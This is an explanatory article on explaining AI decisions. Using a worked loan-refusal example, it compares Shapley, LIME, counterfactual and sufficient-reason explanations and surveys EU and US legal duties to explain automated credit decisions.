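# Explaining AI decisions: which properties of an explanation matter most, and whether all explanations share a general structure

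## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainable AI is the research field that develops and tests ways to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. These decisions range from refused loans and recommended drug doses to a chatbot's answers. The people affected often want to know how the system reached its decision and on what grounds, but for many modern systems even the developers cannot readily tell them.

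Suppose a lender's system approves loan applicants if and only if they have a high income and either low debt or a long credit history. One applicant has a low income, high debt and a short credit history. The system refuses her, and she asks why.

Several answers are true. Her income was low, and the rule approves nobody with a low income. Her debt was also high and her history short, and the rule approves nobody with that combination, whatever they earn. The lender could also give her the rule itself. But these answers are not equally useful to her. If she hears only about her income, finds a better-paid job and reapplies, the system will refuse her again.

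This small loan case raises two questions. The first is which properties make one explanation better than another. The second is whether good explanations share a single form, so that explanations of a refused loan, a drug dose and a chatbot's reply would all have the same parts. Researchers disagree about both questions, even though the loan case is about as easy as a test could be, with a known rule and three pieces of information about each applicant.

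### The basic terms, applied to the refusal

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and whatever explains it the *explanans*. When a lender's system refuses an applicant, the explanandum depends on whether she is asking why it refused her, why it refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it turns away people on low incomes at all. Her low income explains why she was refused. It explains the difference between her and her neighbour only if the neighbour earns more, and no fact about her can explain why the lender has such a rule. Part of the explanans may also go unstated, since "your income was low" explains the refusal only together with the rule that connects income to approval. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the weak foundations of the field, ask researchers to define at least what they are explaining and to whom.

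A *local explanation* accounts for one decision, such as this refusal. A *global explanation* accounts for the system's behaviour over all cases. For the lender, it is the rule itself, under which the system approves three of the eight possible kinds of applicant and refuses the other five. Anyone who has the rule can work out the reason for a particular refusal, but an applicant who knows only that she was refused for her low income can't work out how the system treats high earners in debt. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, suggest that the two may even require different mental abilities, since knowing why one thing happened differs from understanding a whole object.

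A *post hoc explanation* is produced after a decision, by a method separate from the one that made it. The lender's rule doesn't need one because it is what Moshkovitz and colleagues call an interpretable model, with decision logic that is explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow. Now suppose the lender replaces the rule with a neural network, trained on past applications, that happens to approve and refuse exactly the same people. With no rule to read, an analyst could still change the inputs one at a time and watch the output, or fit a simple rule to the network's decisions. Any explanation she then gave the applicant would be post hoc.

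In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to explain a black-box model by building a simpler second model. If the second model matched the original completely, they argue, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. So any second model worth building is either unfaithful to the original or not known to be faithful. They would rather have qualified experts verify a system's outputs and leave the analysis of its internals to technical specialists.

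The dilemma proves less than it seems to. If an analyst tests all eight kinds of applicant and her fitted rule agrees with the network every time, she has a correct account of what the network does, even though its inner arithmetic remains opaque. An explanation can also leave out most of a model and still be right about the part it covers. The dilemma is still a serious practical warning, because a network with hundreds of inputs can't be checked exhaustively, so the faithfulness of a post hoc explanation often remains unknown.

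*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the decision. *Plausibility* is how convincing a person finds it, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the lender's letter gives the applicant's frequent job changes as the reason. She may well believe it, since lenders like steady employment, but the system has no information about her jobs, so the letter is false. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. A longer credit history alone would not have helped her, but many people would find that hard to believe.

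Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what it is supposed to be faithful to. Suppose the lender's program checks income first and stops as soon as it finds a low one. The applicant's debt and credit history then played no part in the run that refused her, so an explanation that cites them describes the program's rule correctly but not what it computed in her case. Moshkovitz and colleagues report this problem in the research literature, where several tests of faithfulness exist and a method can pass one and fail another. They regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases, though not for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on an output. They also regard it as rarely enough. An applicant who hears only about her income, for example, gets a faithful explanation that leaves out half of her problem.

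### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation of the refusal takes the lender's rule as given and shows how it led to this outcome, while a justification defends the rule. That defence can be a factual claim, for instance that people on low incomes default more often, or a claim that the lender may lawfully and fairly turn people away on that ground. Writers on the subject don't always distinguish the two.

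An accurate explanation of a decision doesn't necessarily justify it. If a lender's rule refused everyone whose surname began with a vowel, "your surname begins with a vowel" would be a brief, faithful explanation of an indefensible decision. Longo and colleagues argue more generally that the path from inputs to outputs may be logically correct and still be legally or ethically disputable. They want systems to come with ways to contest a decision, and with statements showing that the path is lawful and free of discrimination.

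The opposite failure is to justify a decision without explaining it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, gives the example of a medical system that defends its advice by citing the eminent physicians who helped to build it. This may persuade people to adopt the system, but they don't learn from it how the system reached its advice or where it is likely to go wrong.

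Longo and colleagues also remark that there is sometimes little reason to explain a decision if the model behind it is inaccurate, unlawful or unfair. That makes sense for the lender, who would do better to fix the model, but it seems backwards for the applicant, because an explanation is one way to discover unfairness. The same manifesto lists discovering hidden biases among the field's benefits.

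### What expert systems could replay, and why it disappointed

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built programs that could explain their own reasoning. These programs, called *expert systems*, stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. The prototype was MYCIN, a medical program that identified infections and advised on drugs. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) describes how MYCIN kept a trace of the rules it used. A user who asked HOW the program had reached a conclusion saw the chain of rules that led to it. A user who asked WHY the program had asked for some piece of data saw the chain of rules linking that question to the goal it served.

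A loan system built this way could immediately and faithfully tell the refused applicant that approval requires a high income and hers is low. It is hard to get an explanation this faithful from today's neural networks. Yet users of expert systems were often dissatisfied with such answers.

Some of the problems with MYCIN's explanations were mundane. The program gave a novice the same answer as it gave its own designer, and its text included variable names from the code and housekeeping rules with no medical content. The more serious problem, which Southwick summarises as "shallow rules give shallow explanations", appeared when the computer scientist William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching. One rule prevented the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under seven. Tetracycline discolours young children's teeth, but nobody had put that reason in the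 program because the rule worked without it.

Mueller and colleagues cite another MYCIN rule with the same gap: if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. Nothing in the program connected the valley with the fungus. Johanna Moore and William Swartout, two researchers of the period, used the term "recap as explanation" myth for the belief that replaying such rules is enough to explain a decision.

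Southwick sorts attempts to improve on the trace by what they add to it, using the example of a car with a dead engine. A bare trace shows that the engine spluttered and that spluttering may mean a faulty fuel filter. A *strategic* explanation gives the plan behind the steps, such as that the program checked the fuel system before the other engine subsystems because the symptoms suggested a fault there. A *deep* explanation gives the mechanism, in this case that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. NEOMYCIN, Clancey's reworking of MYCIN, could give its current strategy when a user asked about one of its questions. Swartout's XPLAIN addressed the missing reasons by generating the expert program automatically from a model of the subject while recording which medical facts supported each part of the program.

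Mueller and colleagues report how users ranked fifteen abilities that a medical diagnosis system might have. The ability to explain decisions to physicians came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. But poor explanations were not the only reason systems like MYCIN failed to catch on. MYCIN's consultations took twenty minutes, users had to type in the patient data by hand, and the wards had no terminals. Better engineering could not have supplied every missing reason, because some causal links in medicine are poorly understood and others would take pages of biology to set out. A chain of justification therefore has to stop somewhere that the user will accept.

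Neural networks are harder to explain than expert systems because engineers don't write a network's rules. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs fit the examples, and the result may contain no step like "check whether income is high". An expert system's rules often came from experts who had put them into words, so explaining them mostly meant translating them back into English. Longo and colleagues point out that in large generative models, a single artificial neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and a network may depend on patterns for which people have no concept. In 2019, Mueller and colleagues expected that the new systems might have difficulty producing even the explanations that researchers had judged inadequate in the early 1980s.

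Another loss concerns justification. The expert behind the tetracycline rule knew how the drug affects teeth, and anyone could have asked that expert for the reason. A pattern that a network has learned from data may have no such person behind it.

### The open problems as researchers list them

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* is a manifesto by Longo and eighteen co-authors from computer science, philosophy, law and other disciplines. It lists 27 open problems in nine categories, shown in the table. The later journal version lists 28. The table's right-hand column, which is not part of the manifesto, relates each category to the two questions about the loan where it bears on either.

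| Category | Open problems | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| New types of AI | Explaining generative and large language models; explaining concept-based learning algorithms | Neither (methods) |
| Current methods | Better attribution methods; removing artefacts from synthesised examples; robust explanations | Properties |
| Evaluation | Human evaluation; a common evaluation framework; the limits of studies with humans | Properties |
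| Use of concepts | Defining the main terms; the relation to trustworthiness; a useful account of understanding | Structure |
| Many dimensions | Multi-faceted explanations; work across disciplines | Structure |
| Human-centredness | Understandable explanations; explanations in human concepts; explanations divorced from reality; causality for action | Properties |
| Adjustment | Fitting explanations to stakeholders, to domains and to goals | Structure |
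| Negative impact | Failed support; criteria for falsifiability; abuse by malicious people; abuse by superintelligent agents | Properties |
| Societal impact | Originality and plagiarism; the right to be forgotten; the power imbalance between individuals and companies | Neither (policy) |

Longo and colleagues concede in their manifesto that no gold standard exists for what makes an explanation good, but they name some candidate properties. One is robustness, meaning that a tiny change in the applicant's file should not produce a completely different reason for the same refusal. This is hard to guarantee because the model itself has to be robust first. Another is falsifiability, meaning that some test could show the explanation to be wrong. The letter about job changes would quickly fail such a test, and without a test nobody can hold the lender to its explanation. Longo and colleagues also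 worry that a poor explanation can lead someone to reject correct advice, or a persuasive one can lead them to accept a mistake. There was little evidence at the time on how people respond to explanations. They cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 works on counterfactual explanations (those that give a smallest change that would have altered the decision) included any evaluation with humans.

The manifesto calls for an inclusive definition of explainability with components that researchers can model and measure separately, which seems to favor one general structure for all explanations. But it also holds that a precise, compact explanation made to fit every domain would have to leave out so much that it would no longer be effective. Details about the patient are central in a clinic, for example, while details about the passengers matter little for a self-driving car. The two positions are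 compatible if explanations share a fixed structure and vary only in content, but the manifesto doesn't establish that they do.

The newer list by Moshkovitz and colleagues is shorter, with four headings (definitions, properties, evaluations and applications), and it suggests that the basic problems have changed little. They find no consensus even on what counts as an explanation. They also used a language model to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% gave a formal definition of what the explanation was meant to achieve, and 11% included a user study. These percentages are rough because Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the model's answers on only 25 items and agreed with 88% of them. The survey also left out the conferences on human-computer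 interaction, where user studies are more common. Still, the gap between 77% and 11% is too wide to be an artefact of the method.

Without agreed definitions, the same explanation of the loan decision can do well under one definition of a property and poorly under another. Several authors list "completeness" among the properties of a good explanation, but they define it differently. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the extent to which a description of the model's behaviour is accurate. For Afroogh and colleagues, it means enough detail about the model's variables and values to understand what the model is doing. For Moshkovitz and colleagues, it means that the explanation covers enough for its intended use. The explanation "the system refuses everyone with a low income, and yours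 is low" does well on accuracy but falls short on detail, because it leaves out debt and credit history. Whether it covers enough for its intended use cannot be judged without knowing whether the applicant wants to check the lender's figure for her income or to apply again next year.

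## Who asks for an explanation and what the law requires

The explanation an applicant needs depends on what she plans to do next, and the system's programmer needs a different one. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) searched more than 100 publications for the aims that explanations might serve. They list 29, from debugging to informed consent, and sort the people who have these aims into five classes: developers, users, affected parties, deployers (those who decide to put a system to use) and regulators. Most of the publications only claimed that explanations serve these aims, and few tested the claim, so the list is better evidence of what people hope for than of what explanations achieve.

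### What each recipient has to do next

A developer has to find and repair faults. Langer and colleagues point out that many classifiers give weight to irrelevant inputs. If the lender's network had learned to penalise applications sent at night, its developer would need to know that, however odd or technical the explanation looked. The explanation can be long, but it must be faithful to the model's inner workings, because she is about to change them. An explanation of one refusal will rarely be enough, since the same fault may affect thousands of other cases.

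A user, as Langer and colleagues call someone like a loan officer or a doctor, has to decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice. A doctor may distrust a reliable system and waste time supervising it, or trust a system too much and follow its mistakes. She needs an explanation that helps her tell good advice from bad, and she may have only a minute to read it. Seeing what information the system used also helps. If a dosing system had no data on a patient's kidneys, a doctor who knows they are failing has a reason to overrule it.

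The refused applicant has to decide whether to correct her data, contest the decision or change her circumstances. Langer and colleagues put fairness first among the aims of affected people, who want to know, for example, whether their gender counted against them. A single explanation is weak evidence of whether it did. A woman who is told only that her income was too low can't tell whether the system would have approved a man with the same income.

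Regulators are better placed to make such comparisons. They must establish whether a system obeys the law across all its cases and who is to blame when it causes harm, so they need both global explanations and records of individual decisions.

Deployers want their systems to comply with the law too, but they also want people to accept them, and a plausible but false explanation may win acceptance as effectively as a true one. The two aims can conflict. In an earlier experiment by Langer and other colleagues on automated personnel selection, participants who received additional information about the system found it more transparent but accepted it less. A full explanation of a selection test may also help candidates game it, which is a legitimate reason for an employer to withhold some details.

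### Explanations work through understanding

Langer and colleagues connect explanations to all these aims with one model. An explanation method gives a person information about the system, which she uses to understand it better. Her improved understanding affects how far she achieves her aim. Context affects both how much she understands and how much that understanding helps her. Technical details that help an expert developer can confuse a novice, and time pressure can prevent either of them from using the details. In one study they cite, the outcome also mattered, because explanations changed how fair people thought a decision was only when the outcome had violated their expectations.

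The model also distinguishes between having a fair system and being able to tell whether it is fair. Langer and colleagues call these the *substantial* and *epistemic* sides of an aim. Explanations can always help with the epistemic side, but often not with the substantial one. An applicant who learns that a lender refuses everyone whose surname begins with a vowel can tell that the rule is unfair, but the explanation doesn't make it fair. An explanation can even help with the epistemic side of trust while reducing trust itself. A doctor who learns where a system fails can better judge how far to trust it, and may trust it less as a result.

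This lets researchers locate a failure. They can ask a person to predict the system's decision in a new case, or to say which inputs would change it. If she can't, the explanation has failed to make her understand the system. If she can but still can't achieve her aim, more explanation may not help.

The claim that every benefit of an explanation depends on understanding is probably too strong. A courteous letter might lead an applicant to accept a refusal even if she learns nothing from it. She could also get the loan by following an instruction to earn more and pay off her debts, while barely understanding the rule. The model fits best when a person's aim depends on knowing something true about the system, such as when she wants to contest a decision.

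### What a refused customer can demand in the EU

Legislators and courts have had to decide what a company must explain to people who can't inspect its system, and their laws and rulings can serve as a rough specification of a good explanation. The most detailed European one is the EU Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

The dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency. According to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that the agency had not provided it. The court enforcing this finding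 then asked the Court of Justice what the agency must do in practice.

The CJEU answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. The description must be concise and intelligible. It must also let her understand which of her personal data the company used in the decision, according to IDPC, the Maltese data protection authority. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. This mattered here because a general account of credit scoring would not have explained why a customer with a good score failed the check.

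The Court held that a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be sufficient, but it did not make this compulsory. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual one.

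A company also can't refuse simply by invoking trade secrets. It must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Much of this follows from the purpose of the right. The GDPR also lets people contest automated decisions, and the Court reasoned that a customer can't do so effectively without understanding how the company reached its decision. Austria's data protection authority took up the ruling within two weeks in a letter to the trade body for financial service providers (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

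### Article 86 of the AI Act and its uncertain date

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the EU's main law on AI, adds a further right to an explanation. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A person has this right if a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

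The GDPR right that the Court interpreted applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also covers a decision by a loan officer who consults a system and then makes up her own mind, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian ministry's manual for businesses, describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or taking legal action.

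It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not amend or postpone it. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

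Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 2 December 2027 for "obligations regarding high-risk systems listed in Annex III" and no separate date for Article 86. That favours the later date in practice, though an FAQ can't change the wording of a regulation.

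Systems already in use create another gap. Under the revised Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.) On this wording, a private lender that installed its system in 2026 and never significantly changed the design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

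### Specific reasons under US credit law

US law has a narrower duty that applies to credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she may request them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or scored too low. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, and more than four are unlikely to help her. But the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

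The agency responsible, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, issued two circulars on how this duty applies to AI. In the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms, including models so opaque that the lender itself can't identify the reasons (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*). In the second, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms if those reasons don't match the real ones. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

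The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B. A lender that calls its model too complex to explain no longer contradicts current CFPB guidance, but it must still comply with Regulation B, which has no exception for complex models.

### NIST's four principles beside the legal texts

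The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but has no power to enforce these principles, published a more general list in 2021. Its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, numbered NISTIR 8312, proposes the following:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
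- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The first principle requires only that an explanation exist, and the next two concern its quality. Explanation accuracy, called faithfulness above, is separate from the accuracy of the decision. The fourth principle covers when the system should decline to answer. For instance, a program that identifies birds should not name a species when someone shows it an apple.

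| NIST principle | GDPR after C-203/22 | Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | On request | On request | With the refusal or on request |
| Meaningful | Concise and intelligible | Clear and meaningful | Specific, but need not say how a factor counted |
| Explanation accuracy | Procedure actually applied | Not stated | Factors actually considered |
| Knowledge limits | Not required | Not required | Not required |

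All three legal texts require an explanation and set some standard for its content. Article 86 doesn't mention accuracy, although a court would be unlikely to call a false explanation meaningful. None of these rights covers the limits of the system's knowledge, perhaps because the rights belong to the person affected, while the professional most needs to know when to ignore a system. The AI Act requires providers to inform deployers about a system's limitations, but the Omnibus postponed that duty.

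### The refused applicant under each law

In the running example, the lender's rule requires a high income and either low debt or a long credit history, and the applicant has none of the three. In the United States, a notice that gives only "income" as the reason would probably be lawful, even though a high income alone would not qualify her. The commentary on Regulation B says that a lender must disclose a factor that triggers an automatic refusal, as low income does here. If the lender instead listed income, debt and credit history, the applicant might conclude that she had to improve all three, when a high income and one of the others would be enough.

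In the EU, she could ask for the procedure and principles behind the refusal. This lender could send her its rule, since the Court's objection to algorithms concerns complexity and the rule fits in a sentence. If a neural network had made the same decision, its numerical settings would be useless to her, so the lender would do better to describe the changes that would have led to approval. Article 86 would add little unless a loan officer had made the final decision with the system's help. The lender would then also have to explain the system's role, if the article applied.

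The Court didn't specify how many such changes a company must describe. The lender might truthfully tell this applicant only that a high income and low debt would have led to approval. If she can't pay off her debts, she may then give up, unaware that a better-paid job and a few more years of credit history would also have qualified her.

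## Which inputs the decision depended on

The lender in the running example approves only people with a high income and either low debt or a long credit history, and it has refused an applicant who has none of the three. Three main kinds of explanation tie such a decision to its inputs. An *attribution* scores each input by how much it contributed to the decision. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a smallest change to the case that would have changed the decision. A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are.

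None of these requires access to the inside of the system, because an analyst can run the system on altered copies of the applicant's file and record the results. The lender's rule distinguishes only eight kinds of applicant, so in this case every calculation can be exact.

### Shapley values divide up the refusal

The most studied attribution method uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the method treats income, debt and credit history as the players, and the refusal as the result they produce together.

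The analyst first needs a baseline case to compare with the applicant's. Suppose it is that of someone with a high income, low debt and a long history, whom the lender approves. The analyst replaces the baseline's values with the applicant's, one at a time, and notes which replacement turns the approval into a refusal. The result depends on the order, so the analyst tries all six orders.

| Order of replacement | Input that turns approval into refusal |
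|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | Income |
| Income, history, debt | Income |
| Debt, income, history | Income |
| History, income, debt | Income |
| Debt, history, income | History |
| History, debt, income | Debt |

Income is decisive in four of the six orders, debt in one and history in one. Their shares of the refusal are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In general, the Shapley value of input *i* is

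φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *d* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others are absent, which here means that they have the baseline's values. It is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The second bracket is the difference that *i* makes once the inputs in *S* are in place, and the first is the probability that exactly those inputs come before *i* in a random order. For income, the difference is 1 when *S* is empty (probability 1/3), when it contains only debt (1/6) and when it contains only history (1/6), which adds up to 2/3. Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a certain short list of conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the whole.

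The formula does not specify what it means for an input to be absent. An analyst with no particular baseline applicant in mind can draw each absent input at random, with both values equally likely. Then v(S) is the chance of a refusal given the known inputs. With nothing known, it is 5/8, because the rule refuses five of the eight kinds of applicant. Low income makes a refusal certain, and so do high debt and a short history together. High debt or a short history alone raises the chance only to 3/4. Income therefore adds 3/8 if it comes first, 1/4 if it comes second and nothing if it comes last, for an average of 5/24. Debt and history average 2/24 each. The three averages sum to 9/24, the difference between 5/8 and 1. Income accounts for 5/9 of that difference, and debt and history for 2/9 each.

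So the shares for debt and history have risen and the share for income has fallen, although neither the rule nor the applicant has changed. Other baselines change the shares more. If the analyst compares her with an approved neighbour who has a high income, low debt and a short history like hers, income and debt get 1/2 each and history gets 0.

Correlated inputs make the choice harder. Suppose that in the lender's records high debt always goes with a short history and low debt with a long one, that each pair is equally common, and that income is high or low equally often in both groups. An analyst who fills in absent inputs from randomly chosen records gets 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 again. But this method tests people with high debt and a long history, who don't exist. An analyst who uses only records that match the facts already known avoids such people and gets 1/3 for each input, because any one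 of the applicant's three facts now determines the decision. However, this second method can give a share to an input the model never uses, merely because it is correlated with one the model does use.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), concludes that they all depend on assumptions of this kind. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the assumptions along with the scores. They describe a Shapley value as underdetermined unless the meaning of "absent" is stated.

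### How SHAP and LIME estimate attributions

An exact calculation requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations, but twenty have more than a million. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly by using the trees' structure. For most other models, analysts have to estimate the values.

KernelSHAP, part of the SHAP family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values for any model. It samples combinations of inputs, fills in the absent inputs from a set of background cases, and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs. It weights the combinations so that the formula's coefficients would equal the exact Shapley values if the sample included every combination.

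LIME, an older method, also fits a linear formula, but uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation. It generates altered copies of the case and fits the formula to the model's outputs on them, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original (Patel, 2026, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*).

In the loan case, a linear fit that weights all eight kinds of applicant equally gives low income a coefficient of 3/4, because the lender refuses all four kinds of low earner and one of the four kinds of high earner. High debt and a short history each have a coefficient of 1/4. If the weights strongly favour files close to the applicant's, all three coefficients shrink towards zero, because no single change to her file would have altered the refusal. Both fits are accurate for the neighbourhood they cover, so LIME's explanation depends on the width of the neighbourhood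 as much as SHAP's depends on the baseline.

A third group of methods uses gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. The lender's yes-or-no rule has no useful gradient, but a neural network's score usually does. A gradient can mislead when the score has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the value is 0.993 higher than at x = 0 but the slope is only 0.034. The slope alone therefore makes a decisive input look irrelevant. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the slope along the path from a baseline to the case, which recovers the 0.993, but it too is sensitive to the choice of baseline.

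### Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons

To find the smallest counterfactuals, the analyst tries single changes to the applicant's file, then pairs. No single change would have led to approval. High income with low debt would have, and so would high income with a long history, but low debt with a long history would not. There are therefore two smallest counterfactuals. One changes income and debt, and the other changes income and history.

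Real inputs are usually amounts, so someone has to decide how to measure the "smallest" change. Earning €5,000 more and owing €5,000 less are equal changes in euros, but one may be harder than the other. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, count more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals. The developers of these methods variously want the changes to be small, few, plausible, diverse or within the person's power. For example, a bank customer can ask for a smaller loan but can't reduce her age, even if a lower age would change the decision.

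Sufficient reasons come from formal logic. A set of facts about the applicant is sufficient if everyone who shares those facts gets the same decision. It is a sufficient *reason* if, in addition, no fact can be dropped from it. The analyst can find one by starting with all three facts and trying to drop each in turn. Dropping debt leaves low income and a short history, which still guarantee a refusal, and dropping history as well leaves {low income}. If the analyst drops income first, neither of the others can go, and the result is {high debt, short history}. These are the only two. (The second has more members than the first, but "smallest" here means only that nothing in it is superfluous.)

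With many inputs, the analyst can't check every possible applicant, and proving that a set of facts is sufficient can be computationally hard. The possible applicants also include combinations of facts that never occur in practice, so a sufficient reason may include a fact that is needed only to rule out those combinations.

A change reverses the refusal only if it breaks every sufficient reason for it, because any reason left intact would still guarantee a refusal. Changing income breaks the first reason, and changing either debt or history breaks the second, which gives exactly the two counterfactuals above.

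### Why all the answers are correct

| Method | Question it answers | Answer for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, against an approved applicant with three good values | How much of the difference between the two outcomes is due to each input? | Income 2/3, debt 1/6, history 1/6 |
| Shapley, absent inputs drawn at random | How much does each input raise the chance of refusal above the average? | Income 5/9, debt 2/9, history 2/9 |
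| Sufficient reasons | Which facts were enough for a refusal? | Low income; high debt with short history |
| Counterfactuals | Which smallest changes would have led to approval? | Income and debt; income and history |

Every entry in the right-hand column follows from the same rule and the same application. The two Shapley results differ because they use different baselines, and the other rows are answers to different questions.

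The explanations also differ in how the applicant can use them. Suppose she discovers that the lender recorded her high income incorrectly. The sufficient reasons show that correcting the error would not reverse the refusal, although both Shapley results suggest otherwise, because her debt and short history are enough for a refusal by themselves. If she wants to reapply, the counterfactuals are even more useful, provided she gets both.

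Attributions lose information that the other two forms keep. A second lender might approve anyone with a high income, and also anyone with low debt and a long history. This applicant's Shapley shares against the same approved baseline would again be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but a better-paid job would get her a loan only from the second lender. She can't tell from the shares which lender she is dealing with, but she could from a complete list of either reasons or changes.

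Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading an attribution as the effect of changing the input. Income has a share of 2/3 in this case, but a higher income would remove none of the obstacle. The shares describe the lender's rule, so they don't show that low earners default more often.

### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Almost none of them minded if the raw scores differed, because methods use different scales, but they did mind if the top inputs, their order or the direction of their effect differed. One recalled that a past bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial according to one explanation and against it according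 to another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, using four data sets and several kinds of model. One data set, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants using seven inputs. For a neural network's predictions on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed even more on German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants using twenty inputs.

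For images, how well the methods agreed depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. When LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches of an image, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. When two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, scored single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

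These figures show that the choice of method matters in practice, but not how often a method is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only when the methods share a baseline and a meaning of "absent". A gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, so some disagreement between them is expected. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and make the same assumptions, then rerunning each with a larger sample to see how much of the difference is estimation error.

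Several newer studies isolate one cause at a time. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the method, model and applicant fixed and ran SHAP again. In one case from German Credit, a neural network had refused a loan with high confidence. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. A lender that took its "principal reasons" from a single run could have given this applicant completely different reasons had it used another run.

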